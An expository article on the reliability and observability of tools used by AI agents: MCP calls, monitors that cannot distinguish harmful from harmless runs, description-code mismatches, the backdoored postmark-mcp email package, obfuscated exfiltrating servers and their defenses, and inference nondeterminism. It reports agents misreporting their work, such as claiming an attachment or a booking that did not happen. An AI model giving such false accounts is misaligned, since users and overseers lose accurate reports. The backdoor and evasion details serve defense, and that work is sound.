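# Reliability and observability of tools used by AI agents

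## The objection to tools that cannot be fully observed or repeated

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Most of these actions are calls to tools. A tool is a program or service, such as a search engine, database, code runner or payment service, that the agent can call to read information or change something. The people who run an agent have usually written few of its tools themselves. They know the rest only from a short description and the results of calls, which may give them little information. A tool may do more or less than its description mentions, and its behavior may change from day to day. This is the basis for an objection to agents in general, which is that people should not let a machine depend on a tool if they cannot see what it really does and cannot count on it to do the same thing twice.

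### One tool call from beginning to end

A small firm might use an agent to create an account for each new customer and send that customer one welcome message. The agent has two tools for this, `create_account` and `send_message`. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes the usual parts of such a system: a language model, a system prompt that sets its role, tools with descriptions in plain language, and conventional code that passes the model's arguments to the tools and the results back to the model. Without that code, called the harness, the model can only produce text.

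Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's *Specification* (2025) describes it as an open standard for linking language-model applications to outside data and tools. Its *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, defines what the harness and a tool server exchange. The harness first requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which lists the inputs and their types in machine-readable form. The harness adds these entries to the text that the model reads, along with the notice that Ana Ruiz has signed up.

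The model then produces structured text containing the tool name `create_account` and, as arguments, Ana's name and email address. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness reads the text and sends the server a request with the tool's name, the arguments and an ID number. The server runs its own code, which adds a row to the customer database, out of reach of both the model and the harness. The server sends back a result under the same ID, with a line of text such as "Account 4127 created" and a flag, `isError`, set to false. The harness adds the line to the model's text, and the model produces its next call, `send_message", with Ana's address and the account number. The account number has to pass through the model's text because the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to treat every request as complete in itself. The mail server returns "OK", and the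 model writes that the job is done.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives a server two ways to report a failure. The server returns a protocol error for a request it cannot process, and a result with `isError` set to true when the tool itself fails. Either way, the server's own code has to detect the failure. A tool may also publish a schema for its output, which lets the harness confirm that a response contains an account number in the right format, but not that the account exists. The server also reports its own name and version, and the MCP documentation tells implementers not to rely on them for security decisions.

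### What a call returns and what it does

A tool's response is what it returns to the agent, and its effect is what the call changes in the world, whether or not the response includes that change. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which describes a method for finding security holes in agents that combine several tools, distinguishes the two by defining a tool's interface as an input format, an output object and possible side effects.

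For Ana's message, the response is the word "OK" and the intended effect is a message in her inbox. But the mail server could return "OK" after putting the message into a queue that never empties. That would be a silent failure, which produces no error and so looks like a success. The server could also send the message but lose its connection before replying, so that the harness reports a timeout for a message Ana has already received. And a call can have unintended effects, such as adding her address to an advertising list.

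An agent's account of what it did can also be wrong, even when the tool works perfectly. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), one agent was asked to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. Another agent described a reservation page it had not looked at, entered two flights in a real calendar as confirmed, and told the user that the booking was complete. The paper recommends judging a run by the state the tools show and by what the run leaves behind, rather than by the agent's account.

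Cases like these are failures of the agent, though it is easy to blame the tools. A language model chooses its tools and their arguments as it runs, so, as *ChainFuzzer* points out, the sequence of calls can vary even between runs with similar inputs. Perfectly repeatable tools would not remove that variation. Conversely, a ten-line script with no model in it can still send Ana two messages if the mail service sometimes delivers twice. An objection to opaque tools applies to the script as much as to the agent, though the script makes the same calls each time.

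How much this matters depends on the call. Looking up whether Ana already has an account is read-only, so it should change nothing. Creating the account is reversible, since the firm can delete a row from its own database, at least until somebody acts on it. Sending the message is irreversible, because a second message can apologise for the first but cannot make Ana forget it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, make a similar distinction between local changes, which a system can roll back, and external effects, which it can only delay, audit or offset once they cross the boundary.

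MCP lets a tool's maker describe these differences with hints that the tool is read-only, that it may destroy data, that repeating a call with the same arguments does no further harm, and that it deals with the outside world. By default, an unlabelled tool is assumed to write data, possibly destroy it, be unsafe to repeat and deal with the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog stresses that a client must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A "read-only" label on an opaque tool is only another description of what it does. Even a call that really is read-only also sends its query to somebody else's machine.

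### Observability and repeatability

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability into control theory around 1960. In his sense, a system is observable if one can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. For example, the motion of a car on a straight road is observable from a record of its position, because one can calculate its speed from that record. A record of its speed alone is not enough, because one can calculate how far the car has gone but not where it started. Two cars a mile apart, always moving at the same speed as each other, would produce identical records.

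For tools, the term is looser and comes in degrees. A tool is observable to the extent that an outsider can work out its state and effects from its outputs, so its observability depends on which outputs the outsider gets. The mail service is poorly observable to an agent that receives only "OK", but much more observable to a harness that can also read the provider's delivery log.

A tool is repeatable if the same call, made in the same state, gives the same response and has the same effect. A weather tool that returns 72 degrees today and 60 tomorrow may be repeatable, because the weather has changed. `create_account` may also be repeatable if it refuses a second request for Ana because she already has an account. When the state is hidden, an agent cannot distinguish a tool that behaves erratically from one that responds consistently to state the agent cannot see.

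Observability and repeatability are separate properties. A program that picks a random number and publishes every step is observable but not repeatable. Repeatability also doesn't make a tool safe, since a tool that forwards a copy of every customer record to a stranger every time it runs is completely repeatable.

### The objection in two strengths

The objection concerns opaque tools, meaning tools whose behaviour nobody can know in full from their descriptions.

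1. Some of the tools that agents call are opaque or not repeatable, so nobody can predict everything that a given call will do.
2. The only evidence of what a call did is its response, and a harmful call can return the same response as a harmless one.
3. A call takes effect as soon as the tool runs, before anyone can examine what it did.
4. Nothing limits the harm that such a call can do.
5. It is unsafe to depend on something whose harmful effects one can neither foresee, detect, stop in time nor limit.

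The strong version of the objection concludes that no agent can safely use such tools for anything. A weaker version keeps the first three premises but replaces the fourth with the claim that some calls do irreversible harm. It concludes only that an agent should not make those calls without a person who can refuse them.

The premise about prediction is hard to deny. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with poorly documented tools, gives search engines as an example of tools that would stay opaque even with better documentation, because even the maker of a neural ranking system cannot predict how it will treat every query. The strong form of the objection therefore depends on the premises about evidence, timing and harm, and it makes the demanding claim that all three hold for every use of every such tool. The premise about harm seems to fail when an agent looks up a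 shop's opening hours through an opaque search engine, since a wrong answer is unlikely to cause unlimited harm.

### Who holds it

No one seems to have published a defense of the strong form of this objection as applied specifically to tools. The closest published argument is about the model. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings calls for a moratorium on generative AI in weapons until developers can reliably predict when it will hallucinate, or produce fabricated output. She extends the ban to every safety-critical system, which she defines as one that can directly or indirectly injure or kill. In her view, human supervision does not justify using generative AI in weapons, because operators under time pressure tend to follow the machine.

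Some of her evidence is dated because it relies on GPT-4, which current models have long surpassed. But her demand for predictable errors doesn't depend on any particular error rate, and she limits it to uses where errors could do more harm. She ranks uses by how non-deterministic they are and how badly they could hurt someone, and accepts those with little potential for harm, however non-deterministic they are. One of her examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that wanders at random but still covers the whole floor.

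Safety-critical engineering does demand determinism. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys its practice before measuring how consistently agents behave. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight-critical software to respond deterministically. Reactor protection systems must do the same, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors. But the survey treats consistency as only one part of reliability. Another is bounded harm, for which the rules set a tolerated rate, such as the FAA's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

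In aviation, the FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) allows some tools to be qualified even if their output cannot be repeated exactly. Tools here are programs that engineers use to build or test flight software, and to "qualify" one is to show that it is dependable enough to replace work that people would otherwise do or check. The order states that "only deterministic tools may be qualified", but it calls the usual definition of deterministic, that the same input produces the same output, too restrictive. It instead requires that one can establish whether the output is correct, so a tool whose output varies counts as deterministic if every possible variation is correct. The order's example is a drawing tool whose output depends on the internal order of its data tables, which the user cannot control. The stricter definition applies only to tools that generate the final code that goes into the aircraft.

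The same order exempts a tool from qualification if some other activity verifies its output. Its wording has been superseded, because the FAA's *Order 8110.49A* (2018) refers to newer standards from 2011, but the exemption still applies under those standards. So a field with some of the strictest rules on determinism has long let engineers use programs they could not vouch for, provided that something else checked the result.

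The weaker form of the objection has plenty of support. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, grants that a developer cannot deterministically guarantee what a model will do. It concludes that some decisions, such as making a large irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. It says that a person should authorise such actions beforehand, that an agent should perhaps never take some actions, and that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. This paper, too, is more concerned with the model than the tool, but its advice applies to both, since a payment to the wrong account is equally lost whichever part failed. MCP's specification goes further on paper, recommending that a human always be able to deny any tool call.

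### When an allowed run and a forbidden run look the same

The objection's best argument is a precise version of its premise about evidence. Chen and colleagues give it in explaining why they built Cordon, a system that holds back an agent's actions until it has checked them together. They call the full list of events in a run (requests, results, changes of state and effects) a history. Any checking mechanism receives only part of that history, called its projection. If a history that breaks the rules and one that obeys them have the same projection, the mechanism cannot reliably determine which one to stop.

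Return to `create_account`. In the history H′ the harness sends Ana's details, the server adds a row to the database and the server returns "OK". In the history H the harness sends Ana's details, the server adds the row, the server also copies her details to an address outside the firm, and the server returns "OK". Suppose that the checker receives requests and responses. Write π for its projection, the operation that keeps those and drops everything else. Then

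π(H) = π(H′) = (request with Ana's details, "OK").

Under any rule, the checker's decision depends only on π, so it must treat both runs alike. It can allow both, which lets the copy out, or stop both, which prevents any customer from getting an account. If it stops runs at random with probability *p*, it catches a fraction *p* of the leaks but blocks the same fraction of honest calls. Using a more capable model as the checker doesn't help, because the argument covers every possible rule. A longer memory doesn't help either if it only holds more of the same observations. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves a similar result for monitors of agents, showing that additional evidence from outside can separate runs that look identical to the monitor, while keeping the same observations cannot.

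Real cases are often less absolute, because a misbehaving tool may leave some mark on the record. According to *The Oversight Gap* (2026), the more alike good and bad records look, the less accurate a monitor can be when it reads the record of a single run, and if they look identical, it can do no better than chance.

Control theorists debated this objection long before AI agents existed. In their setting, a supervisor watches a machine that produces a string of events, some of them invisible, and can disable certain next events. If two strings have the same visible events, the supervisor "will necessarily issue the same control action" for both (*Observability and Decentralized Control of Fuzzy Discrete Event Systems*). *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) restates the condition under which a supervisor can still enforce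 a rule. Roughly, if the rule allows an event after one string, and the same event is physically possible after the other, the rule must allow it there too.

The words "physically possible" matter because limiting a tool's access can make up for not being able to observe it. Suppose `send_message` fetches its template from an outside server. The connection is fine if the tool has read only its own settings, but forbidden if it has just read the whole customer table. A supervisor that cannot detect the reading must permit the connection in both cases or in neither. If the tool loses access to the customer table, the forbidden string can no longer occur, and the supervisor can allow the connection without observing anything more about the tool.

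The argument is relative to a particular view, so it proves less than the strong form needs. It rules out a checker that gets only requests and responses. A checker that also received a log of the server's outgoing connections would have different projections for H and H′, and could stop the copy or at least report it. Such a log is often unavailable when the server belongs to someone else. This also limits Cordon, which works at the point where the harness hands over a call, so a copy made later inside a remote server is outside its view.

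### Depending on what one cannot see into

The general reply to the objection is that people can depend on a tool without seeing inside it if they check, delay or limit its effects. Each measure is a reason to reject a different premise of the objection.

Checking counters the premise that the response is the only evidence (premise 2). After `send_message` returns "OK", the harness can ask the mail provider, by a separate route, whether a message to Ana went out. The FAA's exemption rests on the same idea. But such a check finds only what it looks for, so a query to the customer database will confirm Ana's account without revealing the copy. Delay counters the premise that a call takes effect before anyone can examine it (premise 3). For example, the welcome message can wait in an outbox until it has been checked against the account. Delay works only while the harness still controls the effect,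 which it no longer does once a remote server has Ana's details.

Bounding counters the premise that nothing limits the harm (premise 4), and it is the only one of the three that requires no information about what the tool did. For example, a tool that receives only one customer's address cannot leak ten thousand addresses. The FAA order describes a navigation system that runs on a previously developed operating system, where losing navigation would be a minor failure and misleading navigation a major one. If the engineers partition the system so that a fault in the operating system can shut navigation down but cannot make it misleading, the operating system needs to meet only the criteria for software that can cause minor failures.

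Premise (1), about prediction, is the hardest to dispute. Testing a tool before use narrows the range of surprises, but no finite set of tests can cover every behavior of a search engine, or of a server whose owner can change its code overnight. The reply accepts the principle (5) that one should not depend on what one can neither foresee, detect, stop nor limit, but disputes that agents are in that position. They are partly in that position with the welcome message, because once it has gone to the wrong person, a check can detect the error but not undo it. The protection therefore has to come from holding the message back or from limiting what it can contain and whom it can reach.

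## Tools whose descriptions do not match what they do

Premise (1) of the objection, that nobody can predict everything a call will do, covers two situations. Some tools are too complicated for anyone to predict. In other cases, the maker knew what the tool did but described it wrongly, vaguely or not at all. People can correct a bad description, or at least check for one before letting an agent use the tool.

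### What an agent has to go on

When the small firm's agent picks `send_message`, the model has read the tool's name, its description and the list of its inputs, but not its code. *OpaqueToolsBench* writes a tool as *t* = (*n*, *d*, *p*, *e*), where *n* is the name, *d* the documentation, *p* the parameters and *e* the function that actually runs. Given a user's request *q* and a set of *k* tools, the model produces an output *s* with probability

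P(*s* | *q*, (*n*₁, *d*₁, *p*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *p*ₖ)).

The functions *e*₁ to *e*ₖ do not appear in it. If someone replaced the code behind a description, the model would choose exactly as before, at least until an odd result came back. An agent with a server's source files on its own disk could read them, but MCP passes on only the description.

A bad tool description does more harm when an agent relies on it than it would in an app store. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, point out that software descriptions used to be for people, who could sometimes use their experience to make up for the faults. An agent relies directly on the description to choose a tool and fill in its inputs.

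*OpaqueToolsBench* distinguishes two sources of opacity. In documentation opacity, the tool behaves deterministically and somebody could describe it, but the documentation is inaccurate or missing. Old company systems are often like this, because their rules exist only in the heads of the staff. In intrinsic opacity, the tool itself is too complex to describe fully, as with search engines, large simulations and tools that contain a language model. A search tool's maker could document which subjects it covers, whether it matches keywords, and whether it runs several searches in a row, but not how it will rank the results for every query. (The results of such a tool may also vary between calls when nobody has changed it, which is a separate problem.)

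### When the description and the code disagree

Shi and colleagues measured how often descriptions are wrong. They split what a tool does into its function, Φ, and its effects on the surroundings, Ψ, and compare what the description claims with what the code actually does. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed).

A tool's described function must match its actual function exactly, so overstating it is as much a fault as understating it. For effects, only undeclared ones count as faults. A tool described as possibly writing a log file is consistent even if it never writes one.

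The study divides these mismatches into seven subtypes, and illustrates all of them with a tool for searching files:

| Subtype | What differs | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Function | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage, and merges the results |
| Overclaimed functionality | Function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
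| Misclaimed functionality | Function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Effects | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the entire disk, then searches |
| State mutation | Effects | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the computer, then searches |
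| Data leakage | Effects | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

None of these mismatches requires an attacker. A developer may change the code without updating the description, or describe a planned feature before writing it. Real cases can still be alarming. One tool for submitting orders to a trading exchange was described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code had no approval step and submitted orders immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files "locally" but uploaded them to an outside service.

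To find such cases in bulk, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which analyzes each tool's code without running it. It first collects the function that the server calls, the helper functions that function uses (up to three levels down), and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the code with the tool's description.

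The model's answer depends on how the question is worded. It tends to answer yes when asked whether the description and code are consistent, unless the mismatch is glaring, but too readily reports a mismatch when asked whether they are inconsistent. DCIChecker therefore prompts the model with each question separately. It accepts the answers if they give the same verdict and subtype. Otherwise, a third prompt has the model weigh both sets of reasons against the code and decide.

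The researchers tested the procedure on 400 real pairs of description and code that they had labeled by hand. The first question alone caught 47% of the inconsistent pairs. The second alone caught all of them, but about a fifth of the pairs it flagged were consistent. The combined procedure caught 97%, and about 96% of the pairs it flagged were inconsistent, though it needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 pairs.

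The main survey covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. No description was given for 2,170 of the tools. One likely reason is that the Python toolkit for MCP can take the description from a comment inside the function, and some developers write no comment. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of those with a description. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total. Of these servers, 183 had at least three inconsistent tools each and together accounted for 60% of the cases.

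In 75.2% of cases, the mismatch was one of function. The most common subtype was overclaiming, which made up 35.4% of all cases and usually results in a failed task. The remaining 24.8% of cases were undeclared side effects, which affected roughly 470 tools, or fewer than 3% of those with a description. These cases matter most to the objection because the agent can get exactly the result it wanted while something undeclared also happens.

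The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 9.93%. The hand-labeled sample contained 200 pairs that DCIChecker had flagged, 8 of which were actually consistent, and 200 that it had cleared, 5 of which were inconsistent. But in the whole survey, cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If the same error rates hold there, the checker wrongly flagged about 76 tools and missed about 380. The real share would then be near 13% of the tools with descriptions, and the checker would catch about 83% of inconsistent tools, well below 97%. This is only a rough estimate because it relies on just five misses.

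### A package that changed after people had approved it

Even an accurate description can become false later. The best-known example is `postmark-mcp`, a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Postmark was not involved in the package. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, a developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it on npm under the same name.

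Both companies counted 15 versions that worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer's own address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of harmful packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first bad version.

Sources differ on how long people had trusted the package by then. Koi's report suggests months, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the developer had two days to build trust with the 15 good versions. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, but its figure of about 300 affected organizations is a guess, and Koi sells a product that detects such changes.

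If the small firm had used this package, Ana would have received her welcome message and the agent its usual confirmation, but a stranger would also have received a copy of the message. As in the `create_account` example, the requests and responses would not have revealed the copy. The copies did leave a trace in email logs, which both companies told users to search. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but that did not help people who had already installed it.

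A user can decline to install a new version of a local package, but the owner of a remote server can replace its code at any time without the user installing anything. The tool's description may change too. The release candidate for the July 2026 revision of MCP lets a client cache the tool list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Fetching the list again would reveal a new description, but it would not reveal a change like the one in `postmark-mcp`, which left the description as it was.

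### What each kind of vetting proves

Reading the code is the most direct way to check whether a tool matches its description, and DCIChecker shows that a program can do much of this work. Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute because they look for other problems. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, flagged only 5 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-labeled sample. Reading the code covers only one version of it, and only the code that is available. If a tool sends its input to a remote service, a reader can see that it does so but not what the service does with the input.

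Mismatches are much harder to detect when somebody is hiding them. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 releases of MCP servers that did their advertised job but also contained hidden code for leaking data. After they obfuscated the code (rewrote it to be hard to read without changing what it does), an automatic scan flagged 1 of the 52.

**Trial calls** did better. A test that made three calls to each release, with decoy data for it to steal, flagged 28. It missed code that lay dormant at first, waited for a particular marker in a document, or saved data from one call and leaked it in a later one. A trial shows only what a tool did with those inputs at that time, and only if the tester can observe the effects. It can also come too late, because malicious code can run before the first call. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package posing as the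 official MCP server for the Postgres database, which sent out the computer's name as soon as somebody installed it.

**Pinning a version** means configuring the harness to use only that version, such as 1.0.15. One can also store a hash of the approved files, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in them changes, and check it before running the tool. This check isn't possible with a remote server, because the user doesn't have its files. A firm that had pinned `postmark-mcp` at 1.0.15 would never have run the extra line, but if it had first approved 1.0.16, pinning would have kept the backdoor. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until someone reviews them, and it has to cover the other packages that the tool relies on. In one of Aun and colleagues' releases, the only change was an update to such a package.

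A signature shows who published the files. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the user's software stores the matching public key and accepts any later release with a valid signature from it. Users therefore do not have to review every update, but their software will also accept a harmful update from the same publisher. In the XZ case, which Aun and colleagues cite, a maintainer of the software signed releases that contained hidden code.

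Their own tests show that a valid signature is little evidence of how a tool behaves. They tested releases of five servers, which handled documents, databases, web pages, code checking and mail. The test computer held files on staff, board matters and finance, each containing a random marker string, and a run counted as a leak if a marker reached someone who was not cleared to have it. They ran each of 51 attack cases three times. When the only protection was a signature check with a stored key, 114 of the 153 runs leaked. In six of those, only the agent passed the data on, so 108 leaks can be attributed to the tools. The check did not prevent leaks in the other 39 runs, since every release had a valid signature.

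One of the attacks used a tool that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. Hidden code in the tool kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and attached it to the next invoice that the tool sent. The signature was valid and the service was on the list of permitted destinations. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defense from Meta that restricts the files and addresses a tool can reach, failed to stop this attack in every trial under all seven of its configurations, although the stronger ones blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address. Aun and colleagues' own defense confines each copy of a tool to the data its destination may see, and they detected no leaks in the 153 runs.

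The researchers wrote these attacks themselves and chose ones that a signature check could not stop, so the figure of 114 doesn't measure how often signed tools leak in practice. Signatures are still useful against impersonation, which was half of the trick in `postmark-mcp`. Checking for Postmark's signature would have shown users whether the company stood behind the package. However, Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so users had no genuine release there to compare it with, and the developer could have signed the package with his own key.

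**A reviewed registry** vets tools once for everybody, but a listing shows only that a tool passed the reviewers' checks. A format check alone shows little. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 working servers and found no fatal errors in their input schemas, so a check for such errors would have rejected none of them. The servers in Shi and colleagues' survey came from several large MCP marketplaces, so a listing there did not guarantee an accurate description. Shi and colleagues propose that marketplaces require evidence that a tool's description and code agree before publishing it, and reject plain mismatches.

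Databases of known harmful packages become useful once somebody has noticed the problem. OSV's entry for `postmark-mcp` appeared on 26 September 2025, nine days after the date ThaiCERT gives for the harmful version.

### Labels that the server writes about itself

MCP's labels for read-only and destructive tools put the most important facts about a tool in a form that ordinary software can act on, even when the tool's description is vague. But the labels come from the same server as the description, so they are no more trustworthy than that server. A company that runs its own servers can use the labels to decide which calls need confirmation, as the Model Context Protocol blog suggests. A read-only label from an unknown party's server is not a reason to skip confirmation.

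It would be reasonable for a client to accept a "destructive" label from any server but a "read-only" label only from a trusted one. A false "destructive" label wastes a little of the user's time, while a false "read-only" label may lead to the loss of the user's files.

Many servers supply neither. In the random sample from the registry, 58.8% of the tools had no labels, and each server labeled either all of its tools or none. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined a much larger set of 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that labels were widely used but too coarse. The labels cannot express details such as whether a second action could offset the first, or whether the server can hold an action back until the rest of a job has succeeded. A flight booking and a restaurant reservation might have identical labels even if the flight is non-refundable.

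The software that receives the labels mostly ignores them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced tool calls through 41 open-source programs that connect models to MCP servers. In 39 of them, a "destructive" label made no difference under the default settings. Some of these programs asked the user before ordinary calls regardless of the label, and the others didn't ask at all. Only Codex CLI used the labels to decide whether to ask.

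Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every program asked for the user's approval before running any tool not labeled as safe. Among the destructive tools that their software identified, the tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of the combinations of tool and program, because the server had labeled it as read-only or non-destructive. Including the destructive tools that the software missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. Honoring the labels would therefore help a great deal with careless servers, but it would not protect against a dishonest server, which can label its tools however it likes.

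### Learning a tool by using it

Vetting leaves gaps, which an agent might fill by trying a tool to see what it does. *OpaqueToolsBench* tests this idea with a method called ToolObserver. The agent attempts some tasks with whatever documentation it has, which may be none. A second model, the editor, reads the record of those attempts and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new ones.

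The method has two modes. If there are practice tasks with known answers, the editor sees which attempts succeeded. It drafts descriptions from small batches of attempts, and a further pass keeps only the rules that appear in several batches. If the agent first uses the tools during the task, the editor relies only on returned values and error messages, and it stops when it has no more changes to make.

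The benchmark has three settings. In the first, the agent uses simple functions, such as fetching the weather or calculating the area of a polygon, with their names scrambled and some or all of their documentation removed. In the second, the agent plays chess by choosing at each turn among several unlabeled chess programs, which differ either in strength or in the phase of the game they are good at. In the third, the agent answers hard research questions with unlabeled search tools, each covering a different part of a fixed collection of documents.

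ToolObserver beat the baselines by 18.6% on average. With the simple functions it came close to what good documentation would achieve. When GPT-5 had descriptions but no information about the inputs, it scored zero at first, because it kept calling the functions with no inputs at all. After ToolObserver it got 86% of the tasks right, against 95% with perfect documentation. The results for chess and search, the two settings meant to represent intrinsic opacity, were more mixed:

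| GPT-5's task | Undocumented tools | After ToolObserver | Perfect documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, programs for different phases (best program chosen) | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, programs of different strength (best program chosen) | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Search, specialized tools (correct answers) | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Search, specialized tools and a general one (correct answers) | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

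The method closed most of the gap in one row and about a twentieth of it in two others. The figure for chess programs of different strength somewhat understates performance, because it counts choosing the second-best program as a mistake even when that program would have won. In one search test with the smaller GPT-5-mini, a rival method that only rewrites existing documentation outperformed ToolObserver (7.1% against 3.2%). GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models might well learn faster.

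Learning also uses tokens, the pieces of text by which providers usually charge for a model's work. With the simple functions, where the agent first encounters its tools during the task, ToolObserver used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens than Play2Prompt, the best competing method. ToolObserver learns only about the tools that come up in the task, while Play2Prompt tests every tool separately beforehand, including many that the task never needs. In the hardest version, this testing used about 1.7 million tokens.

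Mistakes were harmless in all of these experiments, since a wrong polygon area hurts nobody and the agent can always start another game of chess. In the hardest version of the simple-function test, GPT-5 needed 3.4 rounds on average before the descriptions settled. If the firm's agent learned `send_message` in the same way, Ana might get three or four trial messages, and trials of a payment tool would cost real money. The firm could let the agent practice on a test account or send the messages to the firm's own address, but it would then have to assume that the tool works the same way for real customers.

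The agent also learns only from the responses it receives. After any number of rounds with version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp`, the editor could have written an excellent description of how the tool sends email and still left out the copies. An agent can learn by trial and error which search tool suits which question, and a bad choice only wastes a query. But before a call that can do damage, the agent needs evidence from a source other than the tool's own responses.

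## Why the same task can end differently, and how to measure it

A tool can match its description exactly and still return different results on different days, and an agent can respond differently to identical results. Suppose the small firm's agent handled Ana's sign-up twenty times from the same starting point. It might create the account and send one message in eighteen runs, omit the message in another, and send it twice in the last. The objection is right that people usually can't count on such a system to do the same thing twice, but the variation has several causes, some of which people can remove.

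### Where the variation comes from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one, which in theory makes the model's output repeatable.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an agent's results consistent, and it can make them worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models on 500 programming problems, with two harnesses and two temperature settings, repeating each test ten times for a total of 60,000 runs. With one harness, lowering the temperature to zero cut the share of problems that the model DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% to 20.4%, and its score still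 varied just as much between repeats. For each combination of model, harness and temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then took different approaches. Makers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally fix the temperature themselves, so users can't change it on many newer models.

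*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why a model's output can still vary at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token. Its server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up those sums. The rounding therefore differs slightly between a busy server and a quiet one. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too.

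The same task can end differently because the load from other users varies, and no single user can see or control that load. A common earlier explanation was that processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor, gives exactly the same result every time.

To measure the effect, He requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from one model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. He then changed the software so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix is slower: a test job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the better of two versions of the fix.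 LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the fix into SGLang, a program for serving models.

Only whoever runs the server can apply this fix, so a firm that rents a model depends on its provider. Even with the fix, changing the machines can change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, found that the number and version of the graphics processors, as well as the batch size, affect the output, most of all for reasoning models. The fix also guarantees the same output only for the same input. An agent's input includes every tool response so far, so one different timestamp in a response can be enough to change the rest of the run.

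The most obvious reason tool responses differ is that the world changes. Prices move, web pages disappear, and a delivery slot that was free at noon is taken by one o'clock. A tester can remove this variation by giving the agent a frozen copy of the data or recorded responses, but frozen data would leave a live agent working with outdated information.

Other people may also be changing the same records. A colleague might create Ana's account by hand just after the agent finds that she has none. A firm can lock a record in its own database while the agent works on it, which makes everyone else wait, but it can't lock another company's booking system. This is easier to prevent in tests. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, reset the database before every run and gave each run its own copy, because runs that share records can affect each other's results.

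Finally, a provider may update a service without telling anyone. For example, a search engine may change its ranking, a booking system may rename a field, or a model provider may serve a new model under an old name. If a firm can't pin a version, it can only check for changes, for example by running the same few test tasks every week.

### Repeatable and reliable

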